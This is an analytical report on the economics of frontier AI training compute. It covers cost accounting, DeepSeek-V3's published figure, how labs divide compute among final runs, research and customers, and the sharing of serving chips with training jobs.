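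High rents lower a training run's amortized cost but raise its opportunity cost. They support a six-year life, which reduces the amortized cost of the three-month run to $167 million. But if the owner could rent out the whole cluster at September's rate of $3.28 per chip-hour, the run would forgo $718 million in rent, more than four times the amortized cost. An owner could not be sure of renting out 100,000 chips at the rate for a single chip, but in a shortage, a developer that counts only depreciation omits most of the run's opportunity cost.

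### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published an unusually clear cost figure that many people misread. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of the V3 model at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with American export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the full training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs.

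When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, many people took the figure for the cost of developing the company's AI. Some concluded that American companies had bought far more chips than they needed. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis called the cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have given only the cost of the final training round.

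The figure was sound. Epoch AI checked it against the size of the model and its training data and found that the chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of that design. The mistake was comparing the figure with other companies' spending on whole fleets of chips.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the fleet behind the model cost about $1.6 billion in servers and another $944 million to operate. It estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and used for trading, inference, research and training. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek has good reason not to disclose how many restricted chips it can use.

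On those estimates, a chip cost about $32,000 on average, including servers, so the 2,048 chips for V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy. If that cost is spread over four years, the run's share is about $2.5 million before energy, a little under half the rental figure of $5.6 million.

The $1.6 billion is 287 times the published figure. Buying 2,048 chips instead of renting them for 57 days accounts for a factor of about 12. The remaining factor of 24 comes from counting the rest of the fleet, which did other work. Changing the price basis can't account for this second factor, which depends on how much research and other business a fleet supports besides the final run.

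Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and likened it to mistaking one part of a product for its entire bill of materials. They said it left out, among other things, the cost of owning the hardware. A $2 rent does include a share of ownership and upkeep, but only for the hours of the run. A fair comparison would set the $5.6 million beside the tens of millions that, according to the same article, Anthropic spent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's run still cost less, but by a much smaller margin than the headlines implied.

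### Level and growth rate

These differences are large, but they hardly affect how fast costs rise. Cottier and colleagues found that frontier training costs since 2016 grew 2.5-fold a year when measured by purchase or rental cost, and 2.4-fold a year when measured by amortized cost. The 90% range for each rate is roughly two- to threefold, and the difference between the amortized and rental rates is not statistically significant. An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gave 2.6-fold a year for rental cost.

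The assumed life of the hardware also has little effect on the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues tried slower and faster depreciation, including an extreme case in which chips lose half their value every year. That case raised costs by 30% on average and left the growth rate about the same. With faster depreciation, a run uses up more of the cluster's remaining value, but less value remains when the run starts, so the two effects partly cancel. Leaving out the models trained on Google's TPUs made more difference than any change of price, and raised the growth in amortized costs to about threefold a year.

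Training time has been growing about 1.2-fold a year, and a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life. Amortized and rental costs should therefore rise somewhat faster than purchase cost, gradually narrowing the gap between the cost of buying a cluster and the cost of using it for one run. The measured growth rates don't show this yet, perhaps because each is based on a slightly different set of models.

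A forecaster who had used amortized cost instead of purchase cost would have started from a much lower figure and forecast a later date for reaching the limit, but the projected costs would have grown at nearly the same rate.

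## How laboratories divide their compute among final runs, experiments and customers

OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. Epoch puts other research at about $4.5 billion, nine times as much, and serving customers at $1.8 billion, nearly four times as much.

These figures are all rental costs. OpenAI owned few accelerators in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used, and Epoch AI also priced the final runs at rental rates. The figures can therefore be compared directly, unlike those people compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

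### Reconstructing OpenAI's 2024 spending

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. They list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together. Epoch also assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over two years, so the $1 billion charge represents $2 billion of spending. If OpenAI spreads it over four years instead, training and research together would come to $7 billion, and the final runs' share would fall from about 10% to 7%. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute, the share would be 12%.

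The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI found the totals plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The documents don't give the cost of individual final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it from the hardware. The largest run was GPT-4.5's. Satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that an H100 rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The (geometric) midpoints of these ranges give:

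63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the three errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the true cost lies between about $200 million and $750 million. Epoch AI's other figures for the same run fall within this range. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining and suggests in a footnote that the total was slightly below the $500 million cost of xAI's Grok 4.

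For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run in the middle of that range would cost about $36 million. Some of the other estimates have very wide ranges. The high estimate for Sora Turbo, a video generator, is a hundred times the low one, and reasoning models such as o1 might have taken an additional 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the model they were built on. Most of these runs probably used much less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the wide ranges matter less than they might seem to.

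The 10% estimate is therefore rough, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of research compute is much more certain. Final runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion to take half. Setting the cluster size, duration and rent for GPT-4.5 all at their high values gives only $1.2 billion.

The share that goes to final runs also depends on the year. Companies pay for training some months before they release a model, so Epoch AI compared spending in 2024 with the cost of final runs for models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5's final run cost $390 million, about four fifths of the final-run total. Without it, final runs would have taken about 2% of OpenAI's research compute.

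### MiniMax and Z.ai

Better spending figures exist for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models each company released. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over four quarters, of which 22.6% went on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, of which 12.3% went on final runs. The equivalent share for OpenAI, before rounding, is 9.6%.

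As with OpenAI, Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. They counted a base model's training once when a company released both the base model and a fine-tuned version. They left out models that a company sold privately without releasing, but thought this made little difference.

The spending totals are much more certain than the cost of the final runs, which Denain and Wu estimated from the number of operations, an assumed utilization and an assumed rental price for chips. An error in that price also distorts the final runs' estimated share of spending, because the totals don't depend on it. If a company paid $3 per chip-hour and the calculation uses $2, the estimated share is a third too low.

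To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the assumed ranges. In each repetition they applied the same rent and utilization to every model, because they thought both depended mainly on the market and the period. This makes the final range wider than separate draws for each model would, because a rent that is too low for one model is then too low for all of them. Even if the operation counts were exactly right, uncertainty about rent and utilization would produce a 90% range from about half the central estimate to twice it, or a share of roughly 6% to 25% for Z.ai.

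Another problem with MiniMax's result is that its video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for a large part of the estimated final-run cost, and MiniMax didn't publish enough to pin down the model's compute. Denain and Wu's central estimate is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They thought a large sum was reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

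A smaller inconsistency is that the article puts utilization during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is about a third of the middle of the main text's, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's figures. Z.ai's $216 million covers fees to outside providers but not hardware the company owns, so its final runs probably took somewhat less than 12.3% of all its research compute.

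The MiniMax total may also be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's total for four quarters, which also includes the quarter before. The two figures may use different definitions. If the higher figure is right, MiniMax's final runs took a smaller share than 22.6%.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can read what others have published, train on a stronger model's outputs, or learn that an idea works before spending money on it. If so, they should be able to put more of their research budgets into final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share it spends on final runs is close to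 OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide errors, so they can't show whether the explanation is right.

### Research compute and customers since 2025

Customers used a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that the company split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

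Over the same period, the final run of OpenAI's main model shrank. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. But OpenAI needed many experiments to make those methods work, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's final runs may therefore have taken even less than 10% of its research compute in 2025. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

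Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 comes from reports in *The Information*, a technology news outlet. Epoch AI estimates inference spending indirectly, from a gross margin of 40% on sales of $4.5 billion. That margin implies that the sales cost Anthropic $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI counts as inference compute. If the $2.7 billion also includes other costs, such as customer support, Anthropic spent less than that on inference.

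The best evidence on Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the split Downing reported, research took more than half of this, or over $4.4 billion, and customers took less than a third by Anthropic's estimate, or under $3 billion.

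Anthropic's research and development expense for the same six months was $9.74 billion, according to a chart in R&D World. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as salaries, and can't be used to estimate research compute. The split may also have changed since June. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

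| Company and period | Compute bill | All research compute | Final runs of released models | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 7% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About half | No estimate | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | No estimate | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | No estimate | Less than a third |
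| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $180 million | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | 12% | 5% |

The percentages are shares of the total compute bill, and the research column includes final runs. The final-run figures for MiniMax and Z.ai apply Denain and Wu's full-year shares to the shorter periods in the table. The figure for OpenAI's 2025 bill is based on Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

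Google and Meta are missing from the table because Epoch AI doesn't know how either company divides its chips among its frontier laboratory, cloud tenants and other AI systems. This gap is important because the idea that laboratories borrow chips for training runs from fleets built for other purposes should fit these two companies best. The companies in the table rent all or most of their compute. Without a published split, we can't test the idea on Google or Meta.

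### What Anthropic has published about its research compute

Anthropic has also released a measurement of how it divides compute within research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI carries out, and how well they oversee AI agents. The company reasoned that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore help in a coordinated slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

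In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For work that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute for the classifiers that screen for misuse. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of effort.

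None of this shows how much of the other 94% went to final runs. A single week would be a poor guide anyway, because a laboratory's allocation during a large run can differ greatly from its allocation a month after the run ends.

Fuller disclosure might not reveal the size of a final training run either. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish an audited summary, for example every two weeks. Their invented example assigns 64% of compute to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips, with smaller shares for safeguards and other research. The capabilities category combines experiments, data generation and the training of new models, so outsiders would still have to estimate the size of the final run, as Epoch AI does now.

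Under Dean and Larsen's definitions, research and customer use can overlap. A company may train on its conversations with customers, in which case the same chip-hour earns revenue and produces research data. This overlap accounts for 2% of all compute in the invented example. Dean and Larsen also define a category for internal inference, which covers evaluations, coding agents used by staff and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Research compute therefore includes a great deal of inference, and a laboratory that uses half its compute to serve customers may run inference on its chips well over half the time.

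### Dollars and operations

The shares of spending in the table are also, roughly, shares of chip-hours, but they aren't shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips wait between jobs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. Engineers work much harder to keep a cluster busy during a final run. If the price per chip-hour is the same for both, the conversion is:

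final runs' share of FLOP = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Here *s* is the final runs' share of research spending, and *r* is utilization in other research divided by utilization in final runs. Nobody has published *r* for these companies. If *r* were one half, OpenAI's final runs, which account for 9.6% of its research spending, would account for 17.5% of its research FLOP. If *r* were one third, they would account for 24%, and MiniMax's final runs, which account for 22.6% of its research spending, would account for 47% of its research FLOP.

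Multiplying a released model's FLOP by ten to estimate OpenAI's total research FLOP could therefore easily give twice the true figure. For a forecast about affordability, the share of spending is the right one to use, because a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug costs as much as a busy chip. The share of spending is also a better guide to how large a run the same fleet could carry, because a chip moved from an experiment to a final run would work at the final run's utilization.

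### Why experiments don't fund the final run

In 2024, OpenAI used about two and a half times as much compute for experiments and other research as for serving customers. The ratio was about three at MiniMax and much higher at Z.ai. OpenAI's split was probably close to even in 2025. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the cost of its final runs, but if they took between 10% and 23% of its research compute, as at the other companies, its experiments used more compute than serving its customers did in both 2025 and the first half of 2026.

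These proportions are far from Nvidia's claim, cited by Lohn and Musser, that inference accounts for 80% to 90% of the compute in AI applications. Nvidia's figure may have been right for AI applications as a whole, since most businesses that use AI models never train a large one. But it greatly overstates how much compute frontier laboratories could move from customers to research. Moving every customer chip to research in 2025 would only have doubled OpenAI's research compute.

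Experiments and customers both help keep the fleet busy when no final run is under way, which reduces the share of the hardware's cost that belongs to the run, but only customers bring in revenue. In 2024, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its inference bill by about $1.9 billion. If it had no other expenses, this surplus would have covered its final runs nearly four times over but less than half of its research compute. OpenAI therefore needed investors' money even before it paid any salaries. Counting only inference and final runs, without experiments, would hide this shortfall.

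Experiments determine whether a large run is worth starting, so a laboratory can't simply skip them to save money. Epoch AI explains GPT-5's size by saying that scaling the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run. A forecast of whether a company can afford a larger run should therefore include the cost of the experiments.

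Cotra's 2020 forecast allowed for costs beyond the final run by assuming that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run. Dividing spending on research compute by the cost of final runs gives about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI, excluding salaries. Some of that compute went to models that were unfinished or never released, so not all of it is a cost of the released ones. Even so, Cotra's range was about right for the smaller companies and probably too low for OpenAI.

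Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a podcast interview that the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development even if this makes it harder to serve customers, according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an unofficial digest of the interview. If the digest is accurate, Anthropic's research doesn't depend on whatever capacity its customers leave unused.

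## Moving the same chips between serving customers and training

DeepSeek serves customers and trains its models on the same type of chip. In an early 2025 account of its serving system, reposted as Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company says it uses all of that system's servers for customers at the daytime peak and moves some to research and training at night. Sharing is therefore physically possible, but it is harder to say how much of a large training run can use shared chips, because training and serving need different networks and timetables.

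### What each job needs

During pretraining, thousands of chips work together on one model. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin, so one slow link or failed chip holds up the rest. If a chip fails or its owner takes it back, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps training on a reserved cluster, even though the system was built to use interruptible chips.

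Chips are harder to move between serving and training when the sites are far apart. A model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the links between training and serving sites at 10 to 200 gigabits a second. Even the fastest of these links takes 40 seconds to carry a terabyte. A pretraining step has to exchange about that much data or more, and it typically lasts seconds or tens of seconds. Spare chips in a distant serving center therefore can't simply join a pretraining run, though a company can lay faster links between its own sites.

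Serving is easier to split up than training, since each copy of the model answers its own customers without waiting for the other copies. But a single copy can still need many chips with fast links between them. DeepSeek, for example, generates text on units of 18 servers, or 144 chips. The stricter requirement is replying quickly at busy moments. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 99% of replies from a model with 7 billion parameters had to begin within half a second. In the Microsoft traffic records they used, the busiest minute of the day had 1.7 times the average request rate, and the busiest second of one five-minute period had 4.2 times that period's average. Chips bought for such peaks are partly idle the rest of the time.

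The simplest form of sharing is to use a training cluster to serve customers once a newer cluster arrives, since its links are already faster than most serving requires. OpenAI's compute spending triples every year and Anthropic's quadruples, according to You. At OpenAI's rate, if the company devoted a third of its fleet to a final run two years ago, that cluster would be about 4% of its fleet today, measured by spending, and customer demand could easily absorb it. The handover keeps the chips useful after the run, which is an assumption behind amortized cost. Chips for the next run still have to come from new purchases or from machines that now serve customers.

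### What a quiet night frees

In *Aryl*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) published a week of records from a cluster of about 4,000 serving chips at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On average, 65% of the chips were in use. The share approached 95% at the evening peak, when demand was about 2.2 times its level before dawn.

Applied to a serving fleet of 100,000 chips, with 5,000 always in reserve, a similar cycle would look like this:

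| Part of the day | Chips serving customers | Chips lent | Chip-hours lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest 8 hours | 95,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle 8 hours | 65,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| Quietest 8 hours | 45,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Whole day | 68,000 on average | 27,000 on average | 640,000 |

The fleet could lend 27% of its 2.4 million daily chip-hours to training. If every lent chip lost ten minutes switching to training and ten switching back, the fleet would lose about 17,000 chip-hours a day, or less than 3% of the time lent. The three-month run priced earlier, on a $4 billion cluster, needs 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the lent time would cover about a quarter of the run.

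None of the lent chips is available around the clock, so a training run that needs the same chips for weeks couldn't use any of them. But if a run could stop for eight hours every day, it could have 30,000 chips for the other sixteen.

DeepSeek's figures allow the same calculation for a real service. In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, its two main models occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800s in each. The difference is:

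(278 − 226.75) × 8 chips × 24 hours = 9,840 chip-hours

That is 18% of the chip-hours that the peak number of servers could have supplied in a day. At this rate, DeepSeek would need 283 days to accumulate the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, compared with 57 days on a dedicated cluster. The hardware would be suitable, since the 2,224 chips in use at the peak slightly outnumber the 2,048 that trained V3, and DeepSeek serves its models in the same number formats it uses for training. However, one day is a small sample, and DeepSeek describes the night's work only as "research and training", which could mean experiments rather than a full training run.

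The arrangement also affects DeepSeek's published profit margin. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), another repost of the account, gives a serving cost of $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour. This is the cost of the average number of servers, so it leaves the night hours to the research budget. If customers had to pay for the peak number all day, the cost would be $106,752, and DeepSeek's theoretical margin of 545% would fall to about 426%. (Actual revenue was much lower, partly because the web and app versions were free.)

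### Lending at ByteDance

ByteDance's researchers designed Aryl, a program that assigns jobs to chips, to use these quiet hours. The serving side decides how many servers to lend and when to take them back. When it recalls some, Aryl first shrinks the training jobs that can run on fewer chips. If that doesn't free enough servers, it stops jobs, choosing which servers to return so that it interrupts as few as possible. A stopped job goes back to the queue and later resumes from its last checkpoint, but many ByteDance jobs saved no checkpoints and had to start over.

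Li and colleagues tested Aryl on 64 chips and then in a simulation of 3,544 training chips and 4,160 serving chips, using 15 days of records from more than 50,000 jobs. Compared with a first-come, first-served scheduler, Aryl cut the average job completion time by a third and raised cluster use by up to 26.9%. Lending and resizing both contributed to these gains, so the figures overstate what lending would do alone.

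ByteDance's training jobs were tiny compared with a frontier run. At the 82% occupancy ByteDance measured, its training cluster delivered about a million chip-hours in 15 days, or about 20 per job. Many small jobs can fill gaps of different lengths, and stopping one loses little work. The difference between training and serving chips was a bigger obstacle to sharing them. ByteDance trained mainly on Nvidia V100s and served customers on T4s, which are weaker and have less memory. At most 21% of the training jobs could run on any type of chip, and ByteDance's support for running one job on both types was only experimental.

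Resizing a job can also change the batch size, the amount of data the model processes in each step. This can stop the model from learning properly, so Aryl resized only large jobs of types known to tolerate it, and only within a set range. These jobs used 36% of the training cluster's resources and ran for 14 hours on average. The same researchers published another paper on elastic scheduling, *Lyra*, in 2023. Such work dates back at least to Gandiva, a 2018 system that could grow and shrink jobs. A more recent example is *LiveR* (2026), which reconfigures a training job while it runs. These methods make interruptions less disruptive, but a large pretraining run would still need thousands of well-connected chips whenever it resumed.

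### Reinforcement learning on borrowed chips

Reinforcement learning is much better suited to borrowed chips. It first generates answers, called rollouts, and then adjusts the model's parameters. Each rollout is a separate inference task, and if its chip becomes unavailable halfway through, another chip can continue from the text written so far.

Wu and colleagues found that when rollouts and training ran on the same chips, rollouts took up to 73% of the time. Their system, RLBoost, keeps training on a reserved cluster and sends some of the rollouts to spot chips, which are spare chips that a cloud provider rents out cheaply but can take back at any moment. In tests on H100s with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, RLBoost trained 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast as a system using only reserved chips, and the same money bought 28% to 49% more training. *Spotlight* (2026) reports a 71.5% discount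 on spot chips, but the saving on the whole job is much smaller because the reserved cluster still costs the full price.

*PEARL* (2026) reports larger gains on software-engineering tasks. Its system, which used a changing supply of interruptible chips, processed 2.17 to 2.79 times as much as one with a fixed set of chips. In both studies, the faster system had extra chips, so much of the gain comes from more hardware rather than better use of the same hardware.

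Reinforcement learning also leaves some of its own chips idle. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of rollouts finish within the first 30% of the rollout stage, and many chips then go unused until the slowest ones finish. *TIDE* (2026) proposes using those chips to train on the finished rollouts. This works less well for image generators, whose rollouts all finish at about the same time. According to *Spotlight*, borrowed chips then sit idle while the reserved cluster trains.

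Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, ran rollouts on chips that were serving customers at the same time. They first replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s and found that the chips used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. This is compatible with ByteDance's 65%, which counts a chip as busy if it has any job at all. Their system, ROSE, keeps the customers' model and the training model on the same chips and gives customers priority. With 16 to 48 dedicated chips and up to 64 borrowed ones, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on the dedicated chips alone, and replies to customers stayed within their time limits.

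This test also used replayed customer traffic, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters. The 18.9% figure depends on how many chips the researchers set aside for that traffic, and a company short of chips would probably set aside fewer. The result still shows that capacity can be borrowed during the day as well as at night, if the borrower can return it within a fraction of a second.

Cursor, which makes programming software, has used borrowed chips to train a much larger commercial model, Composer 2. It built this coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. In the transcript of Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor research lead Federico Cassano says the team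 also took chips from the service running its previous model when few people were using it. The second stage, training on those rollouts, stayed on one cluster. "We can't do a global training cluster," Cassano says.

After each training step, which took 5 to 15 minutes, the new parameters had to reach every site. Few parameters change in a step, so Cursor sent only the differences, which came to a few gigabytes instead of about a terabyte. *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*, by Cursor's inference partner Fireworks AI, gives a higher figure of 3% to 5% of the full model, or 30 to 50 gigabytes. Sending 50 gigabytes every ten minutes takes less than one gigabit a second, which links between distant sites can easily carry even though they are too slow for pretraining. Fireworks sells this service and has reason to play down giant clusters, but it accepts that they can be the right choice for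 pretraining.

### What limits the lending

Switching a server from rollouts back to customers takes tens of seconds, mostly to load the other model. This delay hardly matters if the switch happens once a night, but it is too long for sudden bursts of traffic during the day. When Gao and colleagues tried switching whole chips back and forth, 1% of replies took longer than 1.17 seconds to begin, more than twice the limit, and the rollouts took 31% longer than under ROSE.

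As Lohn and Musser suspected, some chips can run models but are poor at training them. ByteDance's T4s are an example, while DeepSeek's H800s do both jobs. Newer number formats can also limit which chips are usable. Composer 2 trained partly in a 4-bit format, using code written only for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips doing the rollouts also have to produce nearly the same numerical results as those doing the training, because small rounding differences can disrupt learning. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says in the podcast that rollouts can run on several generations of chips. That is an advantage over pretraining, but the need for matching arithmetic limits which chips can be used.

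Software can also make different chips easier to share. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes a program that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The company says the program took "years of significant investment" to build. However, choosing the best chips for each job is much easier than splitting one pretraining run across all of them.

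Growing demand can use up the spare capacity. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term supply, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these purchases reached $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of You's estimate of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, so the company has a strong reason to leave few of these chips idle. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the purchases helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

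A company that runs short of chips at the busiest hour still has spare chips in quiet hours, and the shortage gives it a reason to sell that time to customers. DeepSeek already offers customers a discount at night. The more customers accept such offers, the fewer chips are left for research, and using an hour for training that a customer would have paid for costs the company that revenue.

Even if customer demand fell sharply every night, Anthropic would gain only a modest amount of compute for research. Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's compute goes to serving customers and more than half goes to research. At that split, lending 27% of serving capacity to research, as in the example above, would shift less than 9% of total compute and increase research compute by less than a fifth.

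### Work that still needs a dedicated cluster

Developers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning can move to borrowed chips. Cassano calls it a myth that generating rollouts takes far more computing than training on them. Generating a token takes one pass through the model, while training on it takes the equivalent of three, so with efficient software, rollouts should need only a quarter of the job's chips. Cassano blames poorly optimized open-source software for the much higher shares others report, such as Wu and colleagues' 73%.

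His calculation assumes that the second stage uses every rollout, but some methods discard many of them. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, a step generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the user had requested. The share of work that can move therefore depends on the training method as well as the software. A laboratory with efficient software and few discarded rollouts might move only about a quarter of the work and would need a tightly connected cluster for the rest.

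Pretraining needs a large cluster of linked chips throughout. It took 44.5 of the 56 days of Olmo 3's final run. Commercial laboratories may spend a larger share of their final runs on reinforcement learning, but as long as those runs include a large pretraining stage, they need thousands of linked chips for weeks at a time.

Borrowed chips can still help such a run indirectly. Small experiments, synthetic data generation and evaluations can be split into separate pieces. In 2024, OpenAI used nine times as much compute on research outside its final training runs as on the final runs themselves. Moving some of this work to serving chips frees training chips for the final run. In the example fleet, the 640,000 chip-hours lent each day could replace about 27,000 training chips running experiments around the clock.

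## Who owns the chips: parent companies, cloud providers and lenders

A laboratory must control chips to move them between serving customers and training, but it doesn't have to own them. It can rent them, use part of a parent company's fleet or buy its own. These arrangements differ in who must raise the money to buy the chips and who loses money when they are idle.

### Google

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google had bought chips with the computing capacity of 5 million H100s, three quarters of it from Google's own TPUs, and that the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s was installed and running. Google pays for the whole fleet and divides it among cloud customers, DeepMind and its own products.

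The cloud business takes about half of this capacity, but some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business users. Epoch AI therefore adds two parts:

DeepMind's share of the fleet = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Here 0.35 is DeepMind's assumed share of the cloud half, and 0.57 is its assumed share of the internal half. The result is DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents, as given earlier.

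The range around that figure is wide because Google has disclosed only that it splits use evenly between cloud and internal work, and has not said whether the split measures power, money or computing capacity. DeepMind's share of each half involves what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork", and might be anywhere from 20% to 61% of the cloud half and from 40% to 81% of the internal half.

Other evidence is inconclusive. SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of Google's compute goes to training at DeepMind. With half of the total in the cloud business, that would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else Google runs internally, which seems too little.

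Google's parent, Alphabet, also reported $16.8 billion of shared expenses in 2025, most of it for AI research. DeepMind's compute is cheap because Google designs its own chips and pays no cloud markup. Epoch AI thinks each H100-equivalent costs less than $1 per hour, about half the usual cloud price. If half of the shared expenses paid for compute at that price, DeepMind would have more than a million H100-equivalents for research alone. Epoch AI considers that plausible but perhaps too high.

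When no outside customer is renting a Google chip, Google bears the cost of leaving it idle. It can give the chip to another division or rent it out, so a long idle period is less likely than at a company with only one use for its chips. But it can't simply take back chips that a customer has under contract. On Epoch AI's central figures, about a third of the running fleet serves cloud customers who aren't using Gemini, and about a fifth runs Google's other internal systems. Giving DeepMind all of that fifth would increase its capacity by a little less than half, but Google would have to switch off the AI systems behind search and advertising.

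### Meta

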